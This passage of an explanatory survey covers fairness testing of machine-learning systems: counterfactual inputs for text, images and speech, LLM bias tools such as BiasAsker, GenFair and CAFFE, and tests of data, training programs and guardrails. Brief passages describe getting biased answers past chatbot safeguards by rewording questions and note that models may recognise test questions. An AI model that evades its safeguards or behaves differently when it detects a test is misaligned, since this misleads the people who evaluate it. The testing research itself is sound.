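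## How text, image, speech and language-model systems are tested

To test a credit model, a tester can change the sex field and leave the rest of the record alone. Text, images and speech recordings have no such field. A film review may reveal someone's sex through a name or a pronoun, and a recording carries the speaker's accent throughout. Testers therefore need other ways to produce inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, and Chen and colleagues sort these methods by type of data.

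### Text

The simplest method uses a template, a short sentence with a gap for words that indicate a group. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), for example, wrote 11 templates for testing programs that judge the sentiment or emotion of a text. They filled the gaps with names and phrases that refer to women or men, or to African Americans or European Americans, to produce 8,640 sentences. They compared the programs' scores for sentences that differed in a single word. Other researchers wrote nine templates to check whether programs recognise women's names as reliably as men's, and 30 to check whether translation systems get the gender of a named person right.

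Templates give the tester close control, but critics object that the sentences are too simple. A real review may refer to the same person several times in different ways. Researchers can instead alter real text, as Díaz and colleagues (2018) did when they replaced "old" with "young" in sentences from a blog. This can change more than age, though. Replacing "old friend" with "young friend", for example, also removes the suggestion that the writer has known the friend for years.

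BiasFinder, a tool by Asyrofi and colleagues (2021), alters real text automatically to test sentiment classifiers. Suppose a review contains this sentence:

*Maria saw the film with her brother and found it dull, though she liked the music.*

If a tester changes only the name to "David", the words "her" and "she" seem to refer to someone else. BiasFinder avoids this with named-entity recognition, which finds names in a text, and coreference resolution, which works out which words refer to the same person. It links "her" and "she" to Maria and turns all three words into gaps. Filling them for a man gives:

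*David saw the film with his brother and found it dull, though he liked the music.*

If the classifier labels the first sentence negative and the second positive, the pair violates the fairness condition.

One pair is weak evidence of sex discrimination, because names also suggest age, class and origin. BiasFinder therefore fills each template with many values. BiasRV, a later tool that uses BiasFinder's templates, compares the results for whole sets of names. If a classifier labels as positive 12 of 20 versions with women's names and 18 of 20 with men's names, one unusual name is unlikely to explain the gap.

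ASTRAEA generates sentences from a grammar, a set of rules for combining words and phrases. It applies the rules at random, replaces the words that indicate a group, and checks whether the system's outputs still agree. Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) note in *GenFair* that ASTRAEA can trace unfair results to particular grammar rules but misses any unfairness in language its grammar doesn't cover.

Chen and colleagues list BiasFinder and ASTRAEA under counterfactual fairness because these tools change every word that depends on the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues use the term more strictly, and both tools come closer to testing causal fairness. Changing "she" to "he" keeps the sentence grammatical, but the tools don't work out how Maria's life, or her opinion of the film, would have been different if she were a man.

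Systems that write text need a different oracle. Translations of paired sentences should match apart from the changed words, so testers can measure the translations' similarity. For dialogue systems, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the politeness, sentiment and variety of the replies, and how often they contained words about careers or family. They tested for racial bias partly by replacing Standard English words with African American English equivalents.

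### Images

Testers usually alter photographs with generative adversarial networks, which LIMI also uses to produce realistic records. These networks can represent each face as a latent vector. Denton and colleagues (2019) looked for directions in which moving a vector changes a particular attribute of the face. Moving it in one direction might make the face look older, for example. A tester can then run a smile detector on the original and altered faces and see whether its output changes.

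The main objection is that these networks rarely change one attribute at a time. Muthukumar (2019) pointed out that when a gender classifier makes more mistakes on one skin type, the cause may be hairstyle, facial structure, cosmetics or clothing. If women smile more often than men in the photographs used to train one of these networks, using it to make a face look more female may also widen the smile, and a smile detector that responds to the wider smile is working correctly.

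Muthukumar altered skin type without these networks, by converting each photograph to a colour format that stores brightness separately from colour and then shifting the brightness of the skin. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) instead varied several attributes together, producing grids of matched faces. With a grid, a tester can compare faces that have different skin tones but the same hair length, or the same skin tone but different hair lengths.

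Causal fairness requires a person's hair to stay the same when their sex is changed, while counterfactual fairness may allow the hair to change too. Chen and colleagues found that many image studies claim to produce counterfactual images but apply only the simpler condition, causal fairness. One exception is ImageCFGen, by Dash and colleagues, which combines a generative network with a causal graph. In chest scans, for example, a patient's age affects the relative size of the organs, so a realistic test that changes the age must also change those proportions.

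### Speech

Recordings that differ only in the speaker's accent are hard to produce. AequeVox, a tool by Rajan and colleagues (2022), avoids the need for such pairs by comparing each group's recordings with distorted copies of them. It applies eight kinds of distortion, including background noise, missing fragments of sound, and filters that remove high or low frequencies. It then checks whether the speech recogniser's error rate rises more for one group than for another.

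The usual measure is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words the speaker actually said. Suppose noise raises the error rate from 10% to 14% for native speakers and from 15% to 25% for non-native speakers. The increases are four and ten percentage points, so they differ by six. If the tester's threshold is five points, AequeVox reports a fairness bug.

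This design does not count differences that exist before the distortion. If two groups' error rates are 10% and 30% on clear recordings and noise adds five percentage points to each, the recogniser passes even though it serves one group far worse. Testers should therefore report the original error rates too. According to *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), Rajan and colleagues tested three commercial recognisers on four datasets and found violations affecting non-native English speakers, women and speakers of Nigerian English.

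Groups of speakers may also differ in what they say or how they record it. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) criticise the inconsistent methods of earlier studies and show with a case study that poor practice can lead to wrong conclusions. They recommend analysing as many variables as the dataset records, so that researchers don't mistake a peculiarity of the dataset for a difference between groups. Software engineers have studied speech much less than text or images, but it now has its own survey, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026).

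### Why language models are harder to test

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama, learns from vast amounts of text and can respond to almost any written request. Chen and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing such models for fairness.

Language models can perform an open-ended range of tasks, whereas a sentiment classifier does one job that a tester can write sentences for. The same language model may draft a reference, explain a diagnosis and suggest a career, and it could be fair in one task and unfair in another.

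Bias in the answers is also hard to detect automatically, because many models have safeguards that produce vague or unrelated replies to sensitive questions.

Most of the largest models are closed, so testers cannot inspect their training data, training program or internals and can only run black-box tests.

#### BiasAsker

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BiasAsker*, made an early attempt to automate such tests for chatbots. They collected 841 social groups from three existing datasets and 8,110 biased properties, such as "are poor" or "are violent", from annotations of social media posts. BiasAsker combines groups and properties into three types of question. For women, men and intelligence, the questions might be:

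- Are women smarter than men?
- Who is smarter, women or men?
- Why are women smarter than men?

It then checks whether the chatbot agrees, chooses a group or offers an explanation. Wan and colleagues call an openly expressed preference absolute bias. Relative bias appears only when the tester asks the same questions about each group separately. If a chatbot answers yes to three questions about whether group A is well off, but to only one of the same three about group B, it favours group A without comparing the two.

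Safeguards can hide absolute bias. Wan and colleagues found that Microsoft's chatbot Xiaobing gave a safe reply when asked which of two groups was more stupid, but showed bias when asked which was smarter, so they wrote positive opposites for the insulting properties. Across eight commercial systems and two research models, an average of 20% of questions triggered biased behaviour. The highest rate was 32.83%, which the paper's abstract gives without identifying it as the maximum.

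In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reworded 385 BiasAsker questions, for instance by presenting them as hypothetical, and got more biased answers from six language models. A low rate of biased answers to the original questions may therefore mean only that a model has learned to recognise that kind of question.

A high rate of answers scored as biased can also mislead. Some properties, such as being poor, differ measurably between groups, so a chatbot that names the group with the lower average income may be reporting a statistic. Conversely, a chatbot can pass the test by evading every question.

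Chen and colleagues point out that BiasAsker leaves out questions that ask for a prediction, an explanation or a recommendation. This is a serious gap because people often ask language models for advice, such as which jobs to apply for, and few ask whether women are smarter than men.

### Surveys of bias in language models

Researchers in language processing have written their own surveys. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2024), a prominent example, classifies measures, datasets and ways of reducing bias. Its categories differ from those of Chen and colleagues because it covers only large language models and includes reducing bias as well as detecting it.

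| | Chen and colleagues | Gallegos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | By the information or technique they use, such as predicted outcomes, actual outcomes or neuron activation | By where they apply: the model's internal representations of words, its probabilities for the next word, or the text it writes |
| Datasets | By data type, task and protected attribute | By structure: matched sentences that differ in a group, or prompts for the model to continue |
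| Reducing bias | Not classified | By stage: before training, during training, while the model runs, or after it has written its answer |

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can measure a slight preference directly, while a tester who sees only its written answers has to ask the same question many times to detect it. But a measure based on a model's internals may detect associations that never affect its answers.

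Each survey leaves out something that the other covers. Chen and colleagues treat large language models mainly as a subject for future research, and they don't classify repair methods. The three classifications by Gallegos and colleagues don't include steps such as stating a fairness requirement, judging whether there are enough tests or reporting a bug. A newer survey by Lin and Li (2025) covers implicit bias, which can affect the tone of an answer even when its content is neutral.

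#### Do the benchmarks measure bias?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that lets researchers compare models. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks for stereotyping, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they measured and relied on ambiguous or unstated assumptions. These flaws can affect newer tools such as BiasAsker, which takes some of its social groups from StereoSet.

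The make-up of a test set can also distort the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, used GPT-4o mini to make predictions from tabular records such as the Adult data. Earlier studies had reported that language models did this fairly when given well-chosen examples, but those studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. Balanced sets made the fairness scores look 36% to 138% better than sets with realistic proportions did.

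### Random variation between runs

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from several likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently each time, whereas an ordinary credit model always gives the same output for the same record. If a tester changes the user's stated sex and the language model's answer changes, the cause may be the change of sex or the random choice of words.

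Suppose a model advises 80% of users to ask for a promotion, regardless of sex. A tester submits one prompt from a man and an otherwise identical one from a woman. The probability that the two answers differ is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

so a test with 100 pairs will report about 32 violations, although sex has no effect. In about half of those pairs the man will get the advice to ask, and in the other half the woman will. The net rate from paired audits of employers would be close to zero here, while the gross rate would be 32%. Many tests of language models report only the equivalent of the gross rate.

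Repeating each prompt solves much of the problem. If the tester runs both versions 100 times and the model recommends asking for a promotion in 80% of the man's runs and 60% of the woman's, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 32 percentage points. With only ten runs of each, the same percentages would give a margin of error of about 39 points, and the tester could not conclude that the model treats the man and the woman differently.

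Longer answers need a baseline for similarity. The tester can generate several answers to each version and measure the average similarity among answers to the man's version, among answers to the woman's version, and between the two sets. If all three averages are 0.80, changing the sex has made no measurable difference. If they differ, a permutation test can show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

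Testers often reduce the randomness instead by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely word. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it can also hide or exaggerate bias. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and the probability of yes is 95% for men and 55% for women. At a temperature of zero, it answers yes for both. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, it answers yes for men and no for women, although the difference is only two percentage points.

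Even without randomness, a model's answer may change with any change in wording. Testers can check for this by making an irrelevant change of the same size, such as adding "left-handed" where the test adds "Black". If both words change the answer equally often, the model is sensitive to wording in general, which is a fault but not racial bias.

Chance also affects BiasAsker's measure of relative bias, which is the variance of the rates at which a chatbot favours different groups. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that every system tested showed relative bias. But a chatbot that answers yes at random half the time will have a variance of about 0.01 if the tester asks 25 questions about each group, so a result above zero does not by itself establish bias.

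### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work covers a wider range of requests and judges longer answers, but it relies heavily on comparing single runs.

#### GenFair

GenFair focuses on combinations of attributes, such as being young, Asian, female and poor. Srinivasan and Abdel started with 15 templates and varied them in three ways. They divided each attribute into classes and chose values from each, they strengthened, negated or replaced descriptions, and they tried extreme values such as very young or very old. This gave them 37,000 prompts, of which they used the first 7,000. They then applied eight metamorphic relations to produce a second version of each prompt, and used another program to classify the tone of the answers as happy, sad, angry and so on. They counted a pair as a fault if the tones did not match as expected.

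| Method | Fault rate, GPT-4 | Fault rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 73% | 69% |
| Templates | 54% | 51% |
| ASTRAEA | 39% | 36% |

These figures do not show how often the models were unfair, because some of the relations change more than a protected attribute. In one, a young male nurse who "is recognized" for excellent care becomes a young female nurse who "is not recognized". The second prompt describes a disappointment, so a sadder reply is appropriate. In another, a female beginner becomes a male senior engineer, and the two should get different career advice.

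The comparison with ASTRAEA is also uncertain. Srinivasan and Abdel wrote their own version of ASTRAEA, and it produced far less fluent sentences than GenFair did. Its low fault rate may reflect those sentences more than the original method. They collected only one answer per prompt, and they report the temperature as 0.7 in one place and zero in another. At 0.7, some of the faults would come from random variation in the answers.

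#### CAFFE

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that addresses the range of tasks more directly. The tester first states the purpose of a request, such as asking a question or seeking a recommendation. The tester also records any earlier conversation, the model's settings and how similar two answers must be to pass. This makes a test easier to repeat and to adapt to other tasks, including some that BiasAsker leaves out.

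CAFFE takes its stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs, one of the benchmarks that Blodgett and colleagues criticised. Parziale and colleagues reduced each of its 1,508 sentence pairs to a topic and two groups, and corrected the results by hand. They then used GPT-4o mini to write new prompts for each. They tested three models on 10,858 pairs of prompts and counted a pair as a failure if the similarity of the answers was below 0.9.

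The failure rate depended almost entirely on the similarity measure. One measure, latent semantic analysis, compares texts using patterns of which words occur together. The other compares numerical representations of the texts from BERT, an older language model.

| Model | Failures, latent semantic analysis | Failures, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | about 6% at most |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | under 10% |
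| Llama 2 7B | 93% | under 10% |

Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it found the most failures. But they had no independent judgement of which answers were unfair, so they could not know whether most of those failures were genuine. By the same criterion, a measure that failed every pair would have been an even better choice.

Many of the failures probably reflect ordinary variation. In a later experiment with questions, GPT-4o mini's paired answers had an average similarity of 0.80, well below the threshold. Parziale and colleagues do not report how similar its answers were when they repeated the same prompt, so there is no baseline. Some paired prompts should also produce different answers. One prompt asks how emotional sensitivity affects "the lived experiences of gay men", and its pair asks the same about straight men. A good answer to the first might discuss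 homophobia, which would be out of place in the second.

The same problem affects the comparison with METAL, an earlier metamorphic testing tool. Llama 2 failed 94% of CAFFE's tests on detecting toxic language, against 32% of METAL's, and 99% of its tests on sentiment analysis, against 68%. On questions, both tools had failure rates of about 92%. Parziale and colleagues see the higher rates as a sign that CAFFE is more sensitive. But two answers that give the same verdict on toxicity in different words can still fail CAFFE's test. The researchers acknowledge that not every difference is a fairness bug, and leave the final judgement to a human tester.

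#### Advice and role-playing

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, tested the kind of advice that BiasAsker leaves out. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and submitted each to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 with each of eight descriptions of the user, covering every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. To make the answers comparable, they required a fixed format and a length of about 120 to 150 words.

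Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found that neither GPT-4 nor Llama refused any request. Both models were therefore fair by the test of unequal refusals, which earlier research had often used. The researchers then measured how positive and polite the answers were, and counted hedging expressions such as "might" and "perhaps". GPT-4 used 0.73 hedging expressions per 100 words for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women. Llama's answers were less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men.

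The design is better controlled than GenFair's because only the description of the user changes. But the evidence for the differences is weak. The researchers collected one answer per prompt and compared all 28 pairs of identities on each measure, without correcting for the number of comparisons. The smallest p-value they report is 0.012, while a standard correction for 28 comparisons would require one below 0.0018. They describe the findings as exploratory and call for replication. Repeating each prompt would reduce the noise, and adding prompts would show whether the pattern holds beyond these 30.

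Role-playing adds another kind of task. In BiasLens, which Li, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model answers questions as someone in a particular social role. It covers 550 roles and includes open-ended, yes-no and multiple-choice questions. All six models the team tested gave some biased answers. But a model may be portraying a prejudiced character accurately, so the tester has to decide whether the role excuses the answer.

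#### Systems that look up documents

Closed models limit what testers can learn about the cause of a difference, but testers may be able to inspect some of the software around a model. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* examines systems that search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model along with the user's request. The researchers added 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age, one at a time, to each of 100 texts, giving 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. For each pair, they checked which four documents the system retrieved and whether the model's judgement of the text's sentiment changed.

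In 28.5% of pairs, the added term changed how many of the four documents were toxic. The sentiment label changed in 18% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 30% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33% for Nemotron 8B. Mistral did better than the smaller Llama model and the larger Nemotron, so size alone does not explain the results.

Racial terms accounted for 47% of the changes in retrieval and similar shares of the changes in sentiment. The researchers conclude that racial terms cause the most bias, but these shares depend on how many terms each attribute had. If ten of the 21 terms were racial, they would account for 48% of the changes even if every term had the same effect. The failure rate for each attribute would be more informative.

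The researchers also argue that retrieval is the main source of the unfair results, because the attributes come in the same order at both stages. But the order could be the same because the model and the search program react to the same words. A direct test would change the request while keeping the retrieved documents fixed, then change the documents while keeping the request fixed. The researchers limited chance variation by using a low temperature and a fixed random seed. Adding neutral words would also show how many labels change after any addition to the text.

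#### Newer models and agents

The models in these studies are much older than those in wide use at the end of 2026. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, for example, ran their audit around the start of 2026 but used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. The percentages should not be applied to current models, which may have stronger safeguards or different faults. The test designs are easier to reuse because they require only a model's answers.

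None of these studies tests an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching for job candidates, ranking them and emailing the best ones. Testers would have to compare an agent's actions, such as which candidates it contacts, as well as its words. Random variation is also likely to be a bigger problem, because a chance difference in an early search can affect every later step. To find out whether a candidate's sex matters, testers would need to repeat the whole task many times with each version of the candidate.

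## Which parts of a system are tested

The software tests described so far mostly run a finished model and check its outputs. If a loan model rejects women it would have approved if they were men, the fault may lie in any of the five components that Chen and colleagues distinguish, from the training data to the ordinary software around the model. Most of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo mapped (64) deal with bias in models, while 34 deal with bias in data and 13 with bias from people's decisions during development, such as how they write the requirements. Some studies fall into more than one group.

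### Training data

A fairness bug in training data is a flaw in the records that can make a model trained on them unfair. Testers usually find these flaws by writing a program that analyses the records. Chen and colleagues distinguish bias in the input fields (feature bias), bias in the recorded outcomes (label bias), and bias from how people came to be included in the data (selection bias).

#### Feature bias

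The most obvious possible cause of unfairness is the protected attribute itself. Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Fairway*, tested this by deleting the attribute from the data and retraining the models. According to Chen and colleagues, the new models were about as unfair as the old ones.

Other fields can act as proxies for the missing one, as the postcode did for race in Amazon's same-day delivery. Suppose half of a bank's applicants live in postcode A, where 90% of applicants are Black, and half live in postcode B, where 10% are Black. The rest in both are white. In the past, the bank approved 30% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants in each postcode, so the overall approval rate was 33% in A and 57% in B. A model that uses only the postcode, and approves applicants where the past approval rate was above 50%, will accept everyone in B and no one in A. It will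 approve 10% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, so the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 80 even though the model has no race field.

Li and colleagues' tool LTDD finds proxies by fitting a linear regression between the protected attribute and each other field. If men in the file earn €6,000 more than women on average, the regression shows an association between sex and income. But this doesn't make income a faulty field, because it also bears on whether someone can repay a loan. Other researchers count a field as biased only if it helps to cause the unfair outcome. They draw a causal graph and distinguish the direct path between sex and the decision from the indirect paths through other fields. This is closer to what a tester wants to know, but it requires a correct graph.

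#### Label bias

Labels are the outcomes that a model learns to predict, such as "good credit risk". If prejudiced loan officers assigned the labels, the model will learn their prejudice. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that earlier methods for reducing bias relied on the labels being correct. To check the labels, they train one model on the records of the privileged group and another on those of the unprivileged group. Both models then predict an outcome for every person. If the two predictions differ, the researchers treat that person's label as suspect and remove the record.

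Suppose loan officers used to require an income of €35,000 from women and €30,000 from men. The model trained on women learns the first cut-off and the model trained on men learns the second, so they disagree about everyone whose income is in between. The check detects the double standard, but it flags men in that range as well as women, and it can't show whether the officers were too strict with the women or too lenient with the men.

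The models can also disagree when every label is right. In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, members of one racial group prefer red cars regardless of how they drive. A preference score of 4 corresponds to an accident rate of 6 in that group and 12 outside it. If the label is "high risk" for rates above 9, two accurate models, one for each group, will disagree about every driver with a score between 3 and 5. Models can also disagree by chance, especially if one group's model has few records to learn from.

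The two models can also agree on an unfair label. If the officers unfairly marked down part-time workers of both sexes, both models would learn to do the same. The check is a reasonable way to choose records for a person to review, but deleting those records automatically could remove correct ones.

A test of labels is stronger when it uses independent evidence of the right label. Chen and Joo used facial muscle movements to check datasets of photographs that people had labelled by expression. If a man and a woman show the same movements but only the woman is labelled "happy", the labelling is suspect. They found significant differences between the labels given to men and women in many datasets, particularly for happiness and anger.

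#### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when the way people enter a dataset creates a link between a protected attribute and the outcome. A standard example is COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. It covers one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, so any link between race and recorded reoffending may partly reflect how the police worked there at the time.

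Testers look for selection bias by comparing distributions. Some require equal rates of favourable outcomes across groups, and others require equal numbers of people in each group. A dataset with 1,000 men and 200 women, where half of each group is approved, passes the first test and fails the second. Chakraborty and colleagues apply both tests in later work.

Neither test can show that the sampling was at fault. The first is based on the assumption, known as "We Are All Equal", that a fair dataset would show no association between group and outcome. If women in the population have lower incomes, a perfectly representative sample may fail this test. The second can penalise a dataset for matching the population, since few populations contain equal numbers of every group.

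Mambreyan and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from selection bias. They found that in datasets for training lie detectors, clips of women were labeled "lie" more often than clips of men. They then built a detector that predicted the speaker's sex and labeled all women as lying and all men as truthful. It performed about as well as the best published systems, which suggests that those systems may have exploited the same imbalance.

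### The training program

Even with sound data, the training program can introduce a fairness bug through its data preparation, learning algorithm or settings. The basic test is to change one of these, keep everything else fixed, retrain the model and compare the results across groups. All the program tests in Chen and colleagues' survey use statistical measures as their oracle.

Biswas and Rajan tested data preparation by swapping common preprocessing methods in and out, as did Valentim and colleagues. They found that some methods made the models less fair while others made them fairer. One preprocessing choice is how to handle missing values. Suppose 20% of women's records and 5% of men's lack an income. A program that deletes incomplete records will remove four times as large a share of the women as of the men, and the women who remain may not be typical.

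#### Hyper-parameters

Hyper-parameters are settings that control how a model learns, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. A shallow tree can contain only a few rules, and these may suit the majority better than they suit a small group. Engineers usually choose the settings that give the most accurate model, so they may miss a slightly less accurate one that is much fairer.

Fairway, a method from Chakraborty and colleagues, removes the suspect labels and then searches for such settings, aiming to make the model fairer with as little loss of performance as possible. It tries some settings, uses the results to predict which others look promising, and tries those next. The team tested it on five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and measured fairness by the equal opportunity and average odds differences. They report that Fairway reduced bias without much damage to predictions,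 and that combining the two steps worked better than either alone.

*Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022), by Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, presents Parfait-ML, which looks for a whole range of good compromises. Suppose three settings give these results:

| Setting | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10 points |
| B | 84% | 3 points |
| C | 83% | 5 points |

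Suppose hyper-parameter setting B is both more accurate and fairer than setting C, while A and B each beat the other on one of the two measures. There is no reason to choose C, but A and B are both defensible. Together they form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on both accuracy and fairness. Parfait-ML approximates this front with three kinds of search. The first picks settings at random, the second alters the best settings found so far and keeps the improvements, and the third does the same using some information from inside the program. The tool then analyses the results statistically to identify which hyper-parameters consistently affect fairness.

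Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues compared Parfait-ML with Fairway on logistic regression and decision trees, with equal time for each tool. The results differed in eight comparisons, three on average odds and five on equal opportunity, and Parfait-ML did better in six of the eight. This is modest evidence, since it comes from Parfait-ML's developers and covers only a few hyper-parameters. Fairway generally handles only whole-number and yes-or-no hyper-parameters, and its results depend on which ones the user includes. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* suggests using Parfait-ML's analysis to choose which to include.

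Any search of this kind can select a model that only appears fair, because among hundreds of settings, some will produce a small gap on a particular set of records by chance. The tester should therefore measure the chosen model again on records that the search did not use.

#### Bias-mitigation algorithms

A program may also contain an algorithm meant to make the model fairer, which needs testing too. Biswas and Rajan applied seven such algorithms to 40 highly rated models from a public platform and compared the models' fairness and performance before and after. Qian and colleagues ran several on five common tasks and found that most had some unwanted effect, such as lower accuracy or results that varied more between training runs.

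A mitigation method can narrow the gap between groups without making anyone better off. Suppose a model approves 50% of men and 30% of women, and an engineer replaces a random half of its decisions with refusals. The rates fall to 25% and 15%, which halves the gap. A useful method has to reduce the gap by more than such crude changes do for the same loss of accuracy. Hort and colleagues built Fairea to provide a common baseline for this comparison. Some of the researchers who wrote Chen and colleagues' survey later used it to evaluate 17 mitigation methods with 12 performance measures and 4 fairness measures.

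Mitigation can also remove distinctions that a model ought to make. For example, Hort and Sarro note that students who have done their homework should get higher grades than those who haven't. They found that making a model fairer could weaken its response to such attributes.

#### Compression

Engineers often compress large models so that they will run on a phone. They can store each number less precisely (quantisation), remove connections that contribute little (pruning), or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). Overall accuracy can fall only slightly even when accuracy for one group falls a lot. If a model is right for 95% of 900 people in the majority and 90% of 100 people in a minority, its overall accuracy is 94.5%. If compression reduces accuracy for the minority to 80% and doesn't change it for the majority, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

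The evidence on whether compressing a model increases its bias is mixed. Hooker and colleagues found that pruning and quantisation can amplify gender bias in a model that classifies hair colour in photographs. Xu and Hu tested pruning and distillation on language models that write text, and found less bias in the distilled ones. Stoychev and Gunes tried several compression methods on systems that recognise facial expressions and found no consistent pattern.

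These results conflict less than they seem to, because distillation differs from pruning and quantisation, and bias in generated text differs from errors about hair colour. The studies give no reason to expect compression in general to help or harm fairness. An engineer who ships a compressed model should run the fairness tests on that version, because results for the original may not apply to it.

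### Frameworks and surrounding software

A fairness bug in a framework such as scikit-learn or TensorFlow would be a fault that makes the resulting models unfair. For example, if a library function mishandled categories with very few members, overall accuracy would barely change, but every program that used the function could treat small ethnic groups worse. Testers could look for such a fault by training the same model on the same data with two frameworks and comparing the results for each group.

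Chen and colleagues found many tests that check frameworks for bugs that harm accuracy, but none that check for bugs that harm fairness. Parfait-ML comes close because it varies the settings that libraries offer, but it looks for bad settings rather than errors in the libraries' code.

They also found no fairness tests of the ordinary software around a model. Data storage could cause a bug by leaving some groups out of the records that engineers later use for training. A user interface could also cause one, for example if a bank's online form rejects surnames that contain an apostrophe or have only two letters. Some applications would then never reach the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal the fault. To find such faults, a tester would have to submit complete applications through the form and check which ones arrive.

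Chen and colleagues collected their papers in spring 2023, so both gaps describe the field at that time. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* has since narrowed the second gap for one kind of system by testing the search that selects documents for a language model. It does not cover storage, forms or other ordinary code that most systems share.

### From an unfair output to its cause

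The generators and oracles described earlier can reveal a fairness bug in a model, but an engineer also needs to know what to repair. Chen and colleagues note that many studies list discriminatory instances without explaining them. Of the 95 studies Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, 75 try to find bias, 56 to reduce it and only 21 to explain it, and many do more than one.

Some white-box methods search inside the model for the cause of unfairness. FairNeuron, for example, looks for paths through a neural network that rely on protected attributes, finds the training records that activate them, and retrains the network to use other features for those records. A method by Zhang and colleagues repairs decision trees, using a logic solver to choose which of a tree's final decisions to change while limiting how far the repaired tree departs from the original.

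#### Fairness invariants

Akash and colleagues also use Remi, their tool from the hiring example, to explain bias without inspecting the model's internals. Remi produces "fairness invariants", rules that describe where in the input space a program treats people unfairly. Another of their examples is a simplified program that predicts reoffending, which they ran on 6,908 people from COMPAS.

1. Remi changes each person's sex, along with any dependent field, and runs the program on both versions.
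2. It labels the pair "fair" if the two outcomes agree and "unfair" if they differ. Here 206 pairs were unfair.
3. It trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the people's other characteristics. An ordinary explanation would predict the program's decision, whereas this tree predicts whether the decision depends on sex.
4. It turns each branch that leads to mostly unfair pairs into a rule. In this case a single rule was enough: age at most 20.5 and no more than 3.5 prior offences, which in whole numbers means people aged 20 or under with up to three.
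5. It places the rules in front of the program as a guardrail. If a new person fits a rule, the system withholds the automatic decision and refers the case to a human.

Akash and colleagues judge a rule by its confidence and its coverage. Confidence is the share of people covered by the rule who are treated unfairly, and coverage is the share of all unfair cases that the rule captures. The rule in step 4 scored 100% on both. They could also check the rule against the program's code, which does treat young defendants differently by sex.

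In step 3, Remi can give the tree the original record alone, add the altered record as a separate row, or put both versions in one row. The first and third options worked about equally well. In two hiring programs, the third gave much simpler trees because the tree could compare a person's two college ranks directly.

The guardrails worked less well on harder problems:

| Program | Unfair cases before | Unfair cases after | Fair cases blocked |
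|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, tested for sex | 206 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiring, tested for ethnicity | 2,250 | 2 | 2,670 |
| Risk score with a random element, tested for age | 3,286 | 1,338 | 1,567 |
| One neural network trained on Adult | 7,173 | 4,111 | 1,323 |

In the hiring example, the guardrail blocked more fair cases than unfair ones. That may be acceptable if a human can review the blocked cases promptly, but an employer would have to review nearly 5,000 of 30,000 applications. The risk score results are hard to interpret because a program with a random element, such as a language model, can give two different answers by chance. Some of the 3,286 cases may therefore have had nothing to do with age.

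For neural networks, Akash and colleagues variously report reductions in discriminatory instances of up to 70%, 84% and 95%. Much of the variation comes from how many instances were found initially. They used Themis, ExpGA and LIMI to test 12 networks trained on Adult, and the initial counts ranged from about 7,000 to 74,000. After Remi added its guardrail, between roughly 3,600 and 4,750 remained in every case. The percentage reduction is therefore larger when a generator finds more instances at the start, so the number remaining is more useful. The guardrail always reduced the number of unfair cases, whereas retraining the networks on the instances that Themis had found often increased it.

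A guardrail can also create a new inequality. The reoffending rule removes the difference between men and women by sending young people with few offences to a human reviewer, while everyone else gets an immediate decision. If the review is slow or strict, the system treats people differently by age.

The rules cover only the kinds of people in the sample, and Remi can't learn any rules if the first step finds no unfair pairs. The rules also describe where the unfairness occurs, but not which component causes it. A rule about young defendants could result from biased labels, too few young women in the data or a tree that was too shallow. To find the cause, an engineer would still need to correct these one at a time, retrain the model after each change and check whether the unfair pairs disappear.

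## How much testing is enough

When a repair removes the unfair pairs that testing found, the engineer still has to decide whether to keep testing. The tests may have missed some kinds of applicant, but running more takes time and money. The data may also include too few people to compare every combination of attributes, or may not record which groups people belong to.

### Test adequacy

A common adequacy measure for ordinary software is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Low coverage is a warning, because a line that no test has run could contain any fault. High coverage is much weaker evidence. Suppose a programmer writes these rules for a bank:

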